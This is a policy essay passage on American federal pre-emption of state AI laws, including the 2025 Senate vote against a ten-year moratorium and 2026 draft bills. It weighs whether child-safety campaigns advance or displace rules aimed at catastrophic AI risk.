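Nearly all American laws that deal with AI catastrophe are state laws, which Congress can override, or "pre-empt". In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block most state regulation of AI for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter ban with an exemption for children's online safety, then abandoned it because she thought the wording would still let technology companies exploit children and others. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban.

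This is the best evidence that concern for children can help protect everyone. If the original ban had passed, it could have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 and New York from enforcing the RAISE Act. Many senators also opposed it over states' rights and the interests of musicians, but child safety was a prominent reason, and it swayed a Republican whose vote the sponsors wanted.

Supporters of pre-emption seem to have learned to make concessions on child safety. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a federal law to override state AI laws, but told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. By June 2026, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, a law against unauthorised digital replicas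 of people, and federal age checks. Blackburn had said in 2025 that Congress should pass the Kids Online Safety Act before it blocked state AI laws.

A bipartisan draft from the same month would override state laws "related to AI development" for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Going by that description, a state could probably still limit how chatbots talk to teenagers, because that concerns how companies offer a product, but it would have much more trouble requiring a company to test a dangerous model while building it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

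ABC News (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that by June states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Not every federal plan trades away rules on catastrophe for rules protecting children. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models. Someone worried about extinction might reasonably accept that exchange, since a federal power to stop a release could do more than a state's right to read a safety plan. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

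### First step or substitute

People who see child safety as a first step can cite the alliances it creates. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include Parents RISE!, the Institute for Family Studies and David's Legacy Foundation, alongside ControlAI and Pause AI. Parents' groups bring members and credibility with conservatives, which extinction campaigners often lack. Legislators who have held AI companies responsible for a chatbot may also find it less strange to hold them responsible for a training run. Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy relies on this kind of progress.

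Those who see it as a substitute can point to parents' limited time. A parenting column in ParentMap mentions Hinton's and Bengio's warnings about existential risk, expresses hope that people will act in time, and then turns to what children are doing with chatbots in their bedrooms. This is sensible advice for parents, who can act on their children's chatbot use immediately. But a reader could easily conclude that existential risk is somebody else's job. Politicians can similarly vote for an age limit and tell worried constituents that they have dealt with AI.

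Both readings could be right about different laws. In 2025, one ban threatened both child-safety laws and catastrophe laws, so parents who fought it for their children's sake protected both. The White House's offer separates the two kinds of law, so, as in the choice between the dam and the treaty, parents could protect their own child without protecting everyone else. Hoes and Gilardi found that the public can worry about extinction without neglecting present harms, but negotiators can still give up protection against one to get protection against the other.

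If this is correct, campaigners who want rules to prevent catastrophe should worry less about whether a speech mentions children and more about what the bill contains. If a bill makes companies test their most powerful models and also protects minors from chatbots, parents have reason to support both parts, and opponents cannot satisfy them by conceding only the chatbot protections. Groups such as Parents RISE! would face a harder choice if a federal law gave them most of what they have asked for on chatbots but cancelled state laws on catastrophe. They would have to decide whether to oppose it over a danger that none of their members has yet seen.
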